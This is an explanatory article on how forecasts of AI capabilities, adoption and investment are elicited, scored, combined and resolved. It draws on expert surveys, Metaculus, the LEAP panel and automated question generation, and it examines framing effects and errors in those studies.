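# Structured and crowd forecasting of AI capabilities, adoption and investment

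## How forecasts are made, scored and combined

Structured forecasting of artificial intelligence (AI) means collecting numerical predictions about AI from many forecasters under fixed rules and checking them against events. The subjects include what AI systems will be able to do, how many people will use them at work, and how much money investors will put into them. Research groups survey panels of experts, websites let anyone enter a probability, and traders buy and sell contracts on AI milestones. More recently, researchers have also asked AI systems for forecasts. These methods take more effort than asking one knowledgeable person or extending a trend line from past data. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on the accuracy of the forecasts, which takes specific methods to measure.

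### From opinion to forecast

Experts have offered opinions on the future of AI since the 1950s, mostly in a form that nobody can check. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 published predictions, of which only 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI. Some of the dated predictions still needed interpreting. One author forecast an AI "Omega point" for 2040, and a reader must study the paper closely to work out what would count as one.

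Loosely recorded forecasts also mislead the people who study them later. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed. They had mistaken a column recording how each prediction was reached (for instance, by "expert authority") for one recording who was an expert, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the data again, the groups differed. Researchers working specifically on human-level AI placed 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still repeat the mistaken finding in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

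Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public argument about AI "rarely culminate[s] in precise, falsifiable forecasts". Their panel, known as LEAP, is a series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to collect such forecasts.

A forecast in this stricter sense has a defined event, a date, a probability, and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding the outcome. "AI will transform office work" has none of these. "Generative AI will assist with at least 18% of U.S. work hours in 2030: 50%" lacks only resolution criteria, which would need to name the survey used and define what counts as assistance. Some questions need hardly any judgement to settle. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses templates to generate questions from public datasets, such as whether the number of protests in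 Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's value by a given date.

### Scoring a probability

If an event forecast at 70% doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show the forecast was wrong. Judging probability forecasts requires many questions and a rule for combining the errors.

The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Staff of Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, point out in an analysis of its record that picking probabilities at random is worse, averaging 0.33.

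Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and squaring the errors makes the Brier score proper. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers a simpler scheme that pays a weather forecaster the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. If she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, she expects 0.54 from reporting those probabilities and 0.70 from claiming to be certain of sun, so the scheme rewards exaggeration. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives an example for the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 60% and 0.2625 from reporting 75%.

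Small changes can break this property. Suppose a platform averages each forecaster's score over the time a question stays open, and closes the question as soon as the event happens. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* describes an event with a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the period and no chance afterwards. Honest reporting (60%, then 0%) gives an expected score of 0.168, while reporting 75% and then 0% gives 0.15, where lower is better. Exaggerating helps because only the early forecast counts if the event happens, while its error is averaged with a perfect second-half score if the event does not. Questions of the form "will an AI system do this by 2030?" can have this structure.

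A proper score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events probability p, a fraction p of them happen. She scores (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, so her expected score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score if calibrated |
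|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

On questions where the best available answer is 70%, even an ideal forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21, close to the 0.25 of someone who answers 50% to everything. Good forecasters can therefore score poorly on hard questions. Metaculus staff used this argument against critics who had called its crowd's score on AI questions close to chance. Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, and luck affects scores even within one set. Over 100 independent questions at 70%, the ideal forecaster's average score has a standard deviation of about 0.018.

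Some researchers prefer the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The choice between this and the Brier score matters most for rare events. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who had given it a 0% chance would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty.

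### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is only part of accuracy. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. Anna forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Ben forecasts 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at exactly those rates. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he gets a better score of 0.09 because his forecasts show discrimination, the ability to distinguish days when it will rain from days when it won't.

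Carla sorts the days the same way Ben does, but she says 60% where he says 90%, and 40% where he says 10%. Her calibration is bad, but she still scores 0.18, which is better than Anna's score. A simple rescaling would make Carla's forecasts match Ben's, while no rescaling would help Anna. Miscalibration like Carla's is easy to correct once there is a record to learn from, but discrimination requires knowing something about the events being forecast.

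### Quantities and dates

Many questions about AI ask for an amount or a date. The forecaster then supplies a distribution: for every value x, the probability F(x) that the outcome will be x or less. Each x amounts to a yes-or-no question with its own Brier score. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up those scores over the whole range of possible values:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

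Here y is the actual outcome, and 1[y ≤ x] equals 1 when y is at or below x and 0 otherwise.

In Murphy and colleagues' LEAP survey, the median expert put a 25% chance on AI assisting 9% of U.S. work hours or less in 2030, and a 50% chance on 18% or less. If the figure turns out to be 12%, it is above the 9% threshold, which contributes (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 to the CRPS, and below the 18% threshold, which contributes (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The CRPS adds up these contributions across all thresholds, so it penalizes near misses less. If an event happens in 2030, a narrow distribution around 2031 is penalized much less than an equally narrow one around 2040.

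Metaculus rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1 before scoring. Newer questions can also take separate probabilities for outcomes beyond either end, which is useful for dates because an event may happen after the last date offered or never. The resulting scores look like Brier scores but are generally lower. An uninformative forecast, with probability spread evenly over the range, scored 0.172 on the site's AI questions because thresholds near the ends of a range are easy to get right.

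### Where forecasts come from

Domain experts are people chosen for their knowledge of the subject. LEAP's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. LEAP chose them because policymakers would be likely to consult them, and did not consider their forecasting records.

Superforecasters are people chosen for their past accuracy. The term comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation, a forecasting tournament run in the early 2010s by IARPA, a research agency of the U.S. intelligence services. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators entered a team called the Good Judgment Project and gave the label to the most accurate 2% of forecasters each year. Murphy and colleagues also count later recruits, whom the company Good Judgment Inc. picks from the best performers on its public website. A place in the top 2% for one year must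 owe something to luck, but research they cite found that the group kept its lead over several years. The company reports that the superforecasters' median was 35% to 72% more accurate than any rival research team, though training and teamwork may have contributed as well as selection. Nearly all of this evidence concerns geopolitics. Sixty superforecasters answer LEAP's questions alongside the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Nobody yet knows how to weigh forecasting skill against subject knowledge, and Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for doing so when the question is when human-level AI will arrive.

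In open crowds, anyone who signs up can forecast. Metaculus, for example, publishes a median of its users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, and another version that also weights forecasters by past performance.

Prediction markets collect forecasts through trading instead of surveys. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents can be read as a probability of 30%, and a trader who thinks the probability is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying. Some markets use a scoring rule directly. In a design by the economist Robin Hanson that Neyman describes, people state probabilities in turn, and each receives their own score minus the previous person's, so stating a probability is profitable only if it improves on the current one.

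AI forecasters are language models, usually with search tools, that output probabilities. ForecastBench puts the same questions to AI forecasters, members of the public and superforecasters.

### Combining forecasts

If three forecasters give an event probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, the mean is 33% and the median is 30%. A third rule uses the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds here are 1/9, 3/7 and 3/2. Their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.415, which converts back to a probability of 29%. The choice of rule hardly matters in this case. But if the first forecast were 1% instead of 10%, the mean would fall to 30%, the median would still be 30%, and the geometric mean of odds would give 16%.

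Whether that drop is an improvement depends on why the forecaster said 1%. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and found nothing, another has looked under the second, and each splits the remaining probability evenly. The mean of their forecasts puts the third bed at only 50%. The geometric mean puts it at about 95%, far closer to what anyone who heard both reports would conclude. But forecasters can also give low numbers without such evidence. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who say 1% and 10%, when the person asking has no idea which to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the laws of probability give the plain average, 5.5%, and the geometric mean's 3.2% is too low. Neyman reports that the geometric mean has typically done better on real data, which seems a fair reason to prefer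 it where a few forecasters may have real knowledge of the question.

The choice between medians and means is also partly a matter of convenience. LEAP usually reports medians, which one extreme answer barely affects. It uses means when respondents divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians may not add up to 100%.

Some of the benefit of averaging is arithmetic. If the event in the first example happens, the three forecasters' Brier scores average 0.487, while the mean forecast scores 0.444. If it does not happen, the figures are 0.153 and 0.111. The gap in both cases is 0.042, which is the variance of the three forecasts. A mean forecast can therefore never score worse than its members do on average. The claim that "the crowd beat the typical expert" is true by construction, so a comparison with the best member or with a simple rule is much more informative.

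Averaging forecasts removes more error when the errors are independent. If 100 forecasters are each typically off by 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, their mean will typically be off by 2 points. If the errors have a correlation of even 0.25, the mean will typically be off by about 10 points, and adding a million similar forecasters would barely reduce that. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, split forecasting error into bias, noise and lack of information. Averaging removes the noise but not shared bias. People who forecast AI read many of the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so it isn't safe to assume their errors are independent.

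### Extremizing

Averaged probabilities tend to be too timid. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, found that they could improve the Brier scores of pooled forecasts of international events by pushing the pooled number towards 0 or 1, a step known as extremizing. Their formula is

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a. With a = 2.5, a pooled 60% becomes 73% and a pooled 70% becomes 89%.

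Combined forecasts are too timid partly because the probability scale stops at 0% and 100%. If the right answer is 99%, an individual can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by many, so the mean falls below 99%. A median should avoid this effect, so the researchers were puzzled that extremizing improved their medians too. Their explanation is that sensible forecasters hold back because they know they are missing information. If everyone says 60% and each has a different reason, a person who knew all the reasons could justifiably be much more confident.

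Neyman illustrates the same point with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. An expert who has seen one flip land heads should give a 2/3 probability of heads on the next. If two experts both say 2/3, the right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips. The experts' forecasts are identical in both cases, so a formula that uses only those forecasts cannot be right in both.

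Extremizing can also push a forecast in the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar (2015) define it as a move away from the average outcome, which may not be 50%. Suppose a type of event happens 5% of the time, and two forecasters with independent evidence have both raised their estimates to 20%. Combining their evidence properly gives 54%, but the formula above, with a = 2.5, would lower the forecast from 20% to 3%.

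*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, when forecasters hold different information, a little extremizing is more likely to help than to harm. But Baron and colleagues later found groups whose judgements were already too extreme and needed to be made less so. On AI questions that ask for a quantity or date, Metaculus staff found that the crowd's worst forecasts were overconfident and that extremizing made them worse. The right value of *a* has to be estimated from a record of settled questions similar to the new ones, and for AI that record is short.

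### Naive baselines

A forecasting score needs to be compared with a baseline. The weakest baseline is to forecast 50% every time, which scores 0.25, and many poor forecasts beat it. If about one in ten questions of some type resolves "yes", forecasting 10% every time will score about 0.09. Someone who scores 0.12 on those questions looks very good compared with 0.25 but has done worse than the 10% rule, which requires no thought about individual questions.

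The usual naive baselines for forecasts of quantities are "no change" and "the trend continues", and in AI they differ enormously. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Anyone who expects growth at all will beat "no change" on a series like that, so beating it is not evidence of skill. The extended trend is the more meaningful test. It takes almost no effort to produce, and if a panel of several hundred experts cannot improve on it, their forecasts have added little.

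Analysts who use trend extrapolation as a baseline must still choose which trend to extend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish half the time, where length is how long the tasks take human professionals. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth towards the end. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues noted that extrapolating the longer trend gave week-long projects by the late 2020s, while extrapolating the recent one gave them as early as late 2026. An analyst who chooses between such trends after seeing the outcome can make extrapolation look good or bad, so a fair test fixes the baseline before the questions open. Forecasters' judgement can add the most when a trend breaks, because extrapolation cannot predict the break.

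## How questions about AI are framed

The wording of a question about AI can move experts' answers by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence of this, because random subsets of one large sample received different versions of its questions.

### A survey of 2,778 AI researchers

The survey, part of a series that began in 2016, ran in October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). The 2022 round had 738 respondents from two of those conferences. Respondents from the four added venues held much the same opinions as the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain changes between the 2022 and 2023 results.

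The researchers asked respondents two questions about when machines would surpass people at everything. One was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. The researchers told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases.

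| Year by which the combined forecast reaches 50% | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. Yet the 2023 forecasts put the second milestone 69 years after the first, and the gap was over 60 years in the earlier rounds too.

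The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the other question first gave dates for four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first of an occupation that is hard to automate could well lead respondents to give a later final date, but Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap.

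Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The dates in the table are where the average curve crossed 50%, not the median respondent's answers. On the average curve, the chance of HLMI by 2027 was 10%.

Respondents also forecast 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment processing site. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI system to do it within a year of choosing to. Respondents gave all but six tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. For tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. It's hard to see what respondents could have learned in the 15 months between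 the surveys that would bring "every task" so much closer but hardly affect the individual tasks.

These forecasts date from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for HLMI from a newer but self-selected group of forecasters. Their definition of HLMI covered only cognitive tasks, so the earlier date could reflect progress since 2023, the easier definition, or the kind of person who volunteers for such a survey.

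### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also split their sample by the form of the question. According to AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, half the respondents gave the number of years until they expected HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The two forms should produce the same curve. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" to the first version and "50%" to the second.

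Respondents who gave years put a 50% chance at 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities put it at 34. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the 2023 survey, combines the two. Sarma and colleagues describe framing effects of 10 to 15 years within a single definition, slightly less than the 17-year gap here. The effect also appeared in 2016 and 2022, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible reason is that a list of dates stretching 40 years ahead makes distant dates seem reasonable.

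In a third approach, the researchers asked respondents how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If that progress continued at a constant rate, the median time remaining would be 19 years. This is close to the direct answers about HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation of labor.

Wording also affected answers about catastrophe. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The effect can be much larger when probabilities are small. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they filled in "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

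### What counts as artificial general intelligence

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and related ideas. The term "high-level machine intelligence" alone has several meanings. In an older survey they cite, it meant a machine that could do the work of most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

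Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions. The first requires a single "weakly general" system to pass a set of tests, including SAT mathematics from images of the exam pages, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a conversation in which it must pass for human. The second sets four harder conditions, including general robotic abilities, but the developers can settle the question by credibly stating that their system meets them.

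LEAP's definition appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. AGI has arrived, for the purposes of the question, when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists. (A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as beating top human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.)

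| Question | Includes physical work? | Cost limit | Date of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | None | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Yes | None | November 2030 |
| LEAP, AGI | No | Five times human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Yes | Cheaper than human labour | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, full automation of labor | Yes | Cheaper than human labour | 2116 |

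An AI product might do all office work superbly at twice the cost of human staff but be unable to control a robot. It would count as AGI under LEAP's definition but not as HLMI, because it is too expensive and cannot install wiring. It would also fail Metaculus's robotics condition. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises that condition as too strict because robotics lags behind other areas. The Metaculus definitions may be too lenient in another respect, since a system could pass a series of short tests and still fail at projects that take a person weeks.

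LEAP's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who held both views would put only a 40% chance on AGI by 2050. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so their overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

Differences in definition cannot explain all of the disagreement. LEAP's definition is easier to meet than the survey's definition of HLMI in most respects, since it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, yet LEAP's experts gave a later date. Metaculus users expect a system with robotic abilities about 20 years before LEAP's experts expect one without them. The three groups contain different people who answered at different times, and estimates can change a good deal over time. In March 2026, the website Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the Metaculus general AI question with an estimate of September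 2032, nearly two years later than the estimate in the table.

### Making broad outcomes answerable

A forecasting question about "AI progress" needs an outcome that a third party can check. A benchmark score is the most precise substitute. Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's panel for the highest score any AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, by each of three dates. Their resolution criteria name the benchmark's developer, Epoch AI, as the source, exclude a harder set of problems added later, and allow the researchers to adjust the result if models have trained on the problems. The result will be easy to verify but may not show much about how useful the models are to mathematicians.

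Official statistics are closer to what policymakers care about. LEAP's question on jobs uses U.S. government employment figures for 16 occupations, grouped as white-collar, blue-collar and service work. Customer service representatives are in the service group, so if AI replaced them, the white-collar figure would not change. Employment also changes for many reasons unrelated to AI, and the statistics do not separate their effects from AI's.

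A narrow statistic can have a misleadingly broad name. LEAP's question about "global private investment" in AI uses a series that covers investment in startups that have raised more than $1.5 million, which totalled $130 billion in 2024. The series probably leaves out spending by publicly traded companies, internal corporate research, and data centres, so a forecast of it could be quite accurate and still miss most of an investment boom.

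Written scenarios cover more ground. LEAP's panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by the end of 2030, which included these details:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of jobs that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need a normal amount of editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
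| Research | Literature reviews, few new solutions | Fast improvements, no revolutions | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Slow, with occasional human help | As fast as most people in any U.S. home | Faster than most people in any home, and able to fix the plumbing |

These abilities may not arrive together. AI could reach the "rapid" level in programming while robots remain at the "slow" level, and panelists would then have to decide which matters more. Murphy and colleagues acknowledged this and asked panelists to choose the scenario that matched best overall. One critic objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress and that there was no slower option. A member of the LEAP team replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. This suggests that some of the differences in their forecasts reflect disagreement about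 what AI can already do.

No statistic will show which scenario came true, so LEAP plans to ask its panelists in December 2030. This method, called intersubjective resolution, settles a question by what a group of people later say. (Murphy and colleagues label the question "ground truth", since the survey result will be a fact.) It makes vague but important questions answerable, but the outcome then depends on who sits on the panel in 2030. LEAP's rules fix the mix of professions, with 40% of the panel from computer science and 35% from policy. The outcome may also depend on what panelists have come to regard as normal by then, which no rule can fix.

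Related methods pay forecasters according to how their answers compare with other participants', so researchers can reward accuracy without waiting for an outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute is still testing which of these methods works best. LEAP chose not to resolve one question, about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, and offered prizes for the best explanations instead.

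### The 23% error

In their first LEAP report, in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. But they had asked the experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, so the 23% is an expected share of votes, not the probability of the scenario. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

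Three experts with very different beliefs could all answer 23%:

| Belief about the panel's vote in 2030 | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes |
|---|---|---|
| It will certainly split 23% rapid, 49% moderate and 28% slow | 23% | 0% |
| There is a 23% chance that everyone chooses rapid, and otherwise nobody will | 23% | 23% |
| There is a 46% chance that it splits 50% rapid, 25% moderate and 25% slow, and otherwise nobody will choose rapid | 23% | 46% |

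The chance could be as high as 69% if "rapid" wins with barely a third of the votes whenever it gets any. In general, an answer of 23% is a probability only in the sense that a panelist picked at random in 2030 has a 23% chance of choosing "rapid". The report's wording fits the second row, where either all the panelists choose "rapid" or none do, but nothing in the question justifies assuming that.

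A critic first complained that early summaries left out the words "best matching" and so seemed to give the chance of everything in the rapid scenario coming true. The institute quickly agreed to fix this. It took longer to settle a second confusion, between the share of panelists choosing a scenario and the probability of that scenario. The blogger titotal explained this problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* after discussing it with the institute, which had already revised the report. The corrected text states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

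The correction fixes the description, but some panelists may have misread the question in the same way and entered their own probability for each scenario. Their answers would look the same as everyone else's. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because panelists estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which is a yes-or-no event.

### How questions fail

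Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer show further progress. Developers may then stop reporting scores, so a question about 2030 can lose its data source because AI improved faster than expected. If this happens to a FrontierMath question, LEAP's rules say that the institute and at least three outside experts decide how it resolves.

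Forecasts are also harder to judge when a benchmark changes its problems to stay difficult. The median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts probably underestimated progress, but that score came from one quarter's problems, and the same model might do worse on the next set.

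Other sources disappear because someone reorganises them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that asked about OpenAI's risk ratings for its models. OpenAI then removed the "persuasion" category from those ratings.

The starting figures given in questions also go out of date. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of U.S. work hours, but a revised version of the underlying study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' median forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the first figure and just over four times the second, and it is unknown what they would have forecast had they seen the second. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and gave the current record as 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, but three days before the survey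 closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Some questions also contained mistakes. LEAP's table of blue-collar jobs gave the 2024 total as 4.53 million, a figure copied from the white-collar table, but the rows add up to 4.18 million. The growth rate printed underneath, 2.67%, was correct, but a panelist who calculated it from the totals would have got 11%.

Ambiguity can make a question unusable. LEAP asked what percentage of instructional hours American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. The team had vetted the question, but forecasters still interpreted it in opposite ways, so Murphy and colleagues dropped it from their analysis.

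### Automated question writing

Writing careful forecasting questions takes a lot of human work, and measuring forecasting skill requires hundreds of them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this work using language models that can search the web. The system drafts rough questions from news articles and notes on company revenue, then adds precise resolution criteria. Other AI agents check each question for ambiguity, difficulty and whether an AI system could find the answer. In autumn 2025, the system generated 14,073 questions from 2,500 source texts, and 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates.

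All the questions were due to resolve by the end of the year. In January 2026, three AI agents looked up each outcome, and a fourth, using a different model, stepped in when they disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand. The automated system had made four errors. It gave two wrong answers and failed to annul two questions that nobody could settle properly.

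| | Found in the sample of 100 | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing annulment | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| Errors in resolution | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

Bosse and colleagues compare the first rate favourably with Metaculus, which has annulled about 8% of its questions. But 8% lies inside the interval around their rate, so the sample is too small to establish that the automated questions are better. The automated questions also stayed open for less than three months, which gave their sources little time to disappear. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions less favourably, accepting about 75%, dismissing 17% as trivial or uninteresting, and judging 8% to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

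The three questions that needed to be annulled lacked the data needed to resolve them. A U.S. government shutdown stopped one data collection, and in the other two cases the sources named in the criteria did not publish the required figures. The agents had trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. For example, if a search finds no report that the U.S. Treasury added five Venezuelan names to its sanctions list, the agent still has to check the list itself, which the weaker agents tended not to do. They also tended to trust search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

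The system saves a lot of work, since checking outcomes by hand took 13 minutes per question even with AI help. But its questions were mostly about policy, markets, courts and international affairs, and AI was not among the 12 topics the researchers identified. The error rate of about 5% on such questions may not hold for questions about AI capabilities, where terms are harder to define and benchmarks can change before the resolution date.

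## A standing panel of AI experts

When Grace and colleagues expanded their survey of AI researchers in 2023, most respondents were new, so a change in the results could reflect new people as well as new opinions. LEAP avoids this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it monthly for at least three years. Each survey, or "wave", covers a different subject, but the institute repeats some questions in later waves to see whether panelists have changed their minds.

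### Recruitment

Murphy and colleagues drew up lists of experts in four fields. They also invited the people on *Time* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of influential figures in AI, and 172 others whom invitees recommended.

| Field | People on the full list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
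| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

About 7% of the people on the lists took part. People from industry made up 41% of the lists but only 20% of the participants. The participant counts in the table add up to 280, although Murphy and colleagues report a panel of 339 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarizes answers from 277 experts.

Because so few people responded, the panel could differ from the experts it is meant to represent. The researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to respond, and their main results did not change. But weighting can only correct for characteristics they can observe. If people who expect a lot from AI are more willing to answer long surveys about it, the weighted forecasts will still be too high.

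The institute also invited 67 superforecasters, of whom 60 take part, and about 1,400 members of the U.S. public. Many of the public panelists had been unusually engaged participants in earlier studies, so the group probably pays more attention than the average American, even after weighting to match the population on measured characteristics.

Panelists put a lot of time into the surveys. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median superforecaster 90 minutes and the median member of the public 29 minutes. The Pew Research Center, by comparison, aims for 10 to 15 minutes in its main opinion panel. LEAP also uses proper scoring rules to link pay to accuracy. These payments can only reward forecasts that resolve fairly soon, so panelists have little financial reason to think hard about forecasts for 2100.

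Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and these rationales totaled 1.7 million words over the first three waves. The rationales can show disagreements that the numerical forecasts don't. In the fourth wave, for example, some panelists expected technology companies to hire few beginners because AI would do the work, while others attributed the low hiring to the general state of the economy.

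### Who is the median expert?

"The median expert", a term LEAP's reports often use, is a composite of the panel's answers rather than an actual person. On most questions about quantities, each expert gives a central forecast and the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The researchers then take the median of each of these three numbers separately.

The resulting range shows how unsure a typical expert is, but it leaves out how much the experts disagree with each other. To include both, Murphy and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a full probability distribution and pooled the distributions. The variance of a pooled distribution has two parts:

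total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose one expert forecasts 10% and another 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The experts' own uncertainty contributes a variance of 25 and their disagreement contributes another 25, so the pooled standard deviation is √50, or about 7 points. LEAP's results were similar, with 49% of the variation coming from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them, across all the questions where panelists could express uncertainty. The pooled range is therefore typically about 40% wider than a single expert's range.

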